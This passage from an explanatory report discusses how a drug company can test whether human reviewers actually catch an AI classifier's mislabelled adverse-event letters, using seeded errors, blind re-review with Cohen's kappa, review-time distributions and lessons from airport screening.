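Airport security law already has rules of this kind. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* forbids any signal that a test image is coming and requires a message after the screener responds to the image or misses it. Only authorised people may manage the test-image system, which must store each screener's results for at least 12 months. If the system shows pre-recorded images of complete bags, the library must be large enough that a screener shouldn't see the same image twice within 12 months.

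Buser and colleagues note that screeners who meet threats only as test images may assume that a bag is safe once they see a message that no test is present. The drug company should therefore never tell reviewers that a letter wasn't a test. Real letters should simply continue through the process.

### Blind re-review and kappa

In a blind re-review, an expert reads letters the reviewer has already checked but does not see the AI's label or the reviewer's answer. This is close to the repeated check that the auditors rank highest. It uses real letters, which avoids the objection that the test material is artificial.

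The simplest result is the share of letters on which the two agree, but when serious reports are rare even two careless people will agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance agreement is the product of the shares of letters that each person labels "serious", plus the same product for "non-serious". Kappa is 1 if the two always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. The table compares three possible reviewers with an expert who labels all 8,150 letters correctly.

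| Reviewer | Errors caught, out of 50 | Correct labels changed | Agreement with expert | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 99.4% | 0 |
| Catches 70%, no false overrides | 35 | 0 | 99.8% | 0.82 |
| Catches 70%, changes 2% of correct labels | 35 | 162 | 97.8% | 0.28 |

The reviewer who signs everything scores higher on simple agreement than the reviewer in the bottom row, who protects 35 patients. Kappa ranks these two correctly. But it gives equal weight to a missed serious report and an unnecessary alarm, so the reviewer in the bottom row scores far below the one in the middle row, although both catch the same number of errors. The company should therefore publish figures for both kinds of error alongside any kappa.

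Kappa also needs enough cases of both kinds. A random 200 letters from the non-serious pile would contain about one serious report, and a single changed answer could move kappa from 0 to 1. If both people label all 200 "non-serious", the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa suits the flagged pile much better. About 97 of 200 flagged letters would have a wrong label, so the expert could learn a lot in two days. For the non-serious pile, seeded cases take less work.

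High agreement between a reviewer and an expert doesn't prove that either is right, because an expert who trained the reviewer may have passed on a misunderstanding. To reduce this risk, the organisation could choose an expert from outside the team and have a panel settle disagreements.

### Review times

Review times are better evidence that a review was cursory than that it was careful. A reviewer who checks 100 letters in an eight-hour day has an average of just under five minutes for each.

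The company should look at the whole distribution of review times, because an average can hide token reviews. If a reviewer spends nine and a half minutes on each of half the letters and signs each of the others after three seconds, her average is almost five minutes, which is what her manager expects.

Signs of activity can also be misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied substantially between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. Clicks, time spent and self-reported confidence would therefore have been poor measures of their oversight.

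Review times are more useful when the company combines them with reviewers' results on seeded errors. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload began to detect fewer test images after ten minutes. The drug company could likewise check whether its reviewers catch fewer seeded errors late in the day or when they hurry.

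### Which indicators has anyone validated?

Ghanem's framework includes a table of seven conditions for effective human review, with indicators for each. It is a useful checklist, but it concerns people who oversee software, and Ghanem reports no new experiment. The last column of the table below compares the indicators with evidence from other work.

| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | Evidence that it measures error-catching |
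|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded faults without AI help | Airport test images predict covert-test results |
| Time | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue | Very short times rule out careful reading; longer ones show little |
| Information | Audit of decision records for missing fields | Not validated |
| Judgement before the machine's answer | Share of decisions with an earlier human answer; rate of disagreement | A small experiment supports the practice, not the indicator |
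| Vigilance | Seeded catch rate over time; override rate against the machine's error rate | Airport evidence for seeded cases; only arithmetic for overrides |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | Not validated |
| Authority to halt the system | Time needed to stop it in a drill; record of drills | Not validated |

The seeded catch rate is the only measure with good evidence from working professionals, and that evidence comes from people screening X-rays of luggage. No study discussed here has tested whether a reviewer's seeded catch rate predicts how many of an AI classifier's real errors she catches at work. The drug company could run a version of the covert-test comparison itself by checking reviewers' seeded catch rates against the missed reports that experts later find.

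The unvalidated indicators can still be worth collecting, because a missing field or a manager with a conflict of interest is a problem in itself. But a company shouldn't present good results on every indicator as proof that its reviewers catch errors.

### How people can game the tests

An override quota is probably the easiest measure to game. If managers told the reviewer to override 1% of the labels, she would have to change about 82. She could meet the quota by changing the labels on 82 letters chosen at random, which would correct half an error on average and give about 81 patients' letters the wrong label. A limit on overrides would also do harm, by discouraging her from changing doubtful labels.

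Reviewers can also learn to recognise test letters. An old brand name or an unusual phone number may reveal that a letter is a test, and colleagues may warn each other about letters they have seen. Screeners at one airport told researchers that about a third of the test images looked unrealistic. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets secret and changing them regularly. It would also help to give colleagues different letters and to ask a few former reviewers to try to pick out the fakes.

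Reviewers are more likely to game a test when their scores have consequences. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, according to Buser and colleagues, which gives screeners a reason to prepare for the test instead of the work. The scores may also be too noisy to justify rewards or penalties. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% would, by chance, score below 60% on a test of 59 seeded errors about one time in twenty.

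Managers may have more to gain from a good result than reviewers do. They could fill the library with obvious errors, leave out the busiest weeks or report only the catch rate. The quality department should therefore choose the letters and publish the catch rate with the false-override rate, the test size and the range of uncertainty.

### What should follow a failed test?

The right response depends on why reviewers missed the errors, which the pattern of results can help to show. If one reviewer does badly while her colleagues do well on similar letters, she probably needs training. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose test-image scores fall below a threshold, and often they must also recertify before returning to the X-ray machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the answer is known to be wrong. Those cases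 must not come from the secret test library, because reviewers could then pass the next test from memory.

If everyone's catch rate falls late in the day or when the queue is long, the company should lower the caseload. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually moved to another position after about 20 minutes. A drug-safety reviewer may not need to switch that often, but she could alternate between reading letters and phoning doctors.

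To find out whether seeing the AI's label makes reviewers miss errors, the company could show the label on a random half of the seeded letters and hide it on the rest. If reviewers catch clearly more errors without the label, the company should move to blind review. With only 30 letters in each half, though, a difference of 10 percentage points could easily be chance.

If reviewers still fail with training, enough time and no label on the screen, the company has to stop counting their review as a safeguard. It can suspend the AI's use for this task, or keep the AI and justify its use on the assumption that nobody catches its mistakes. Suspension helps only if the replacement is better, so before switching, the company should use the same library to test people reading unlabelled letters. It should also decide in advance what score will trigger a suspension, because managers who depend on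 the AI will be tempted to lower the standard once they know the result.

A failed test also casts doubt on the reviewer's earlier work. If she catches 10% of errors instead of 70%, then 45 of the 50 missed reports are still labelled "non-serious", not 15. The company should have somebody else reread the letters she cleared since her last good result, starting with medicines that have known dangerous effects. This may be a few weeks' letters if the company tests continuously. A company that tests once a year may have to reread a whole year's letters, and will already have missed the legal deadline for nearly every serious report it finds.
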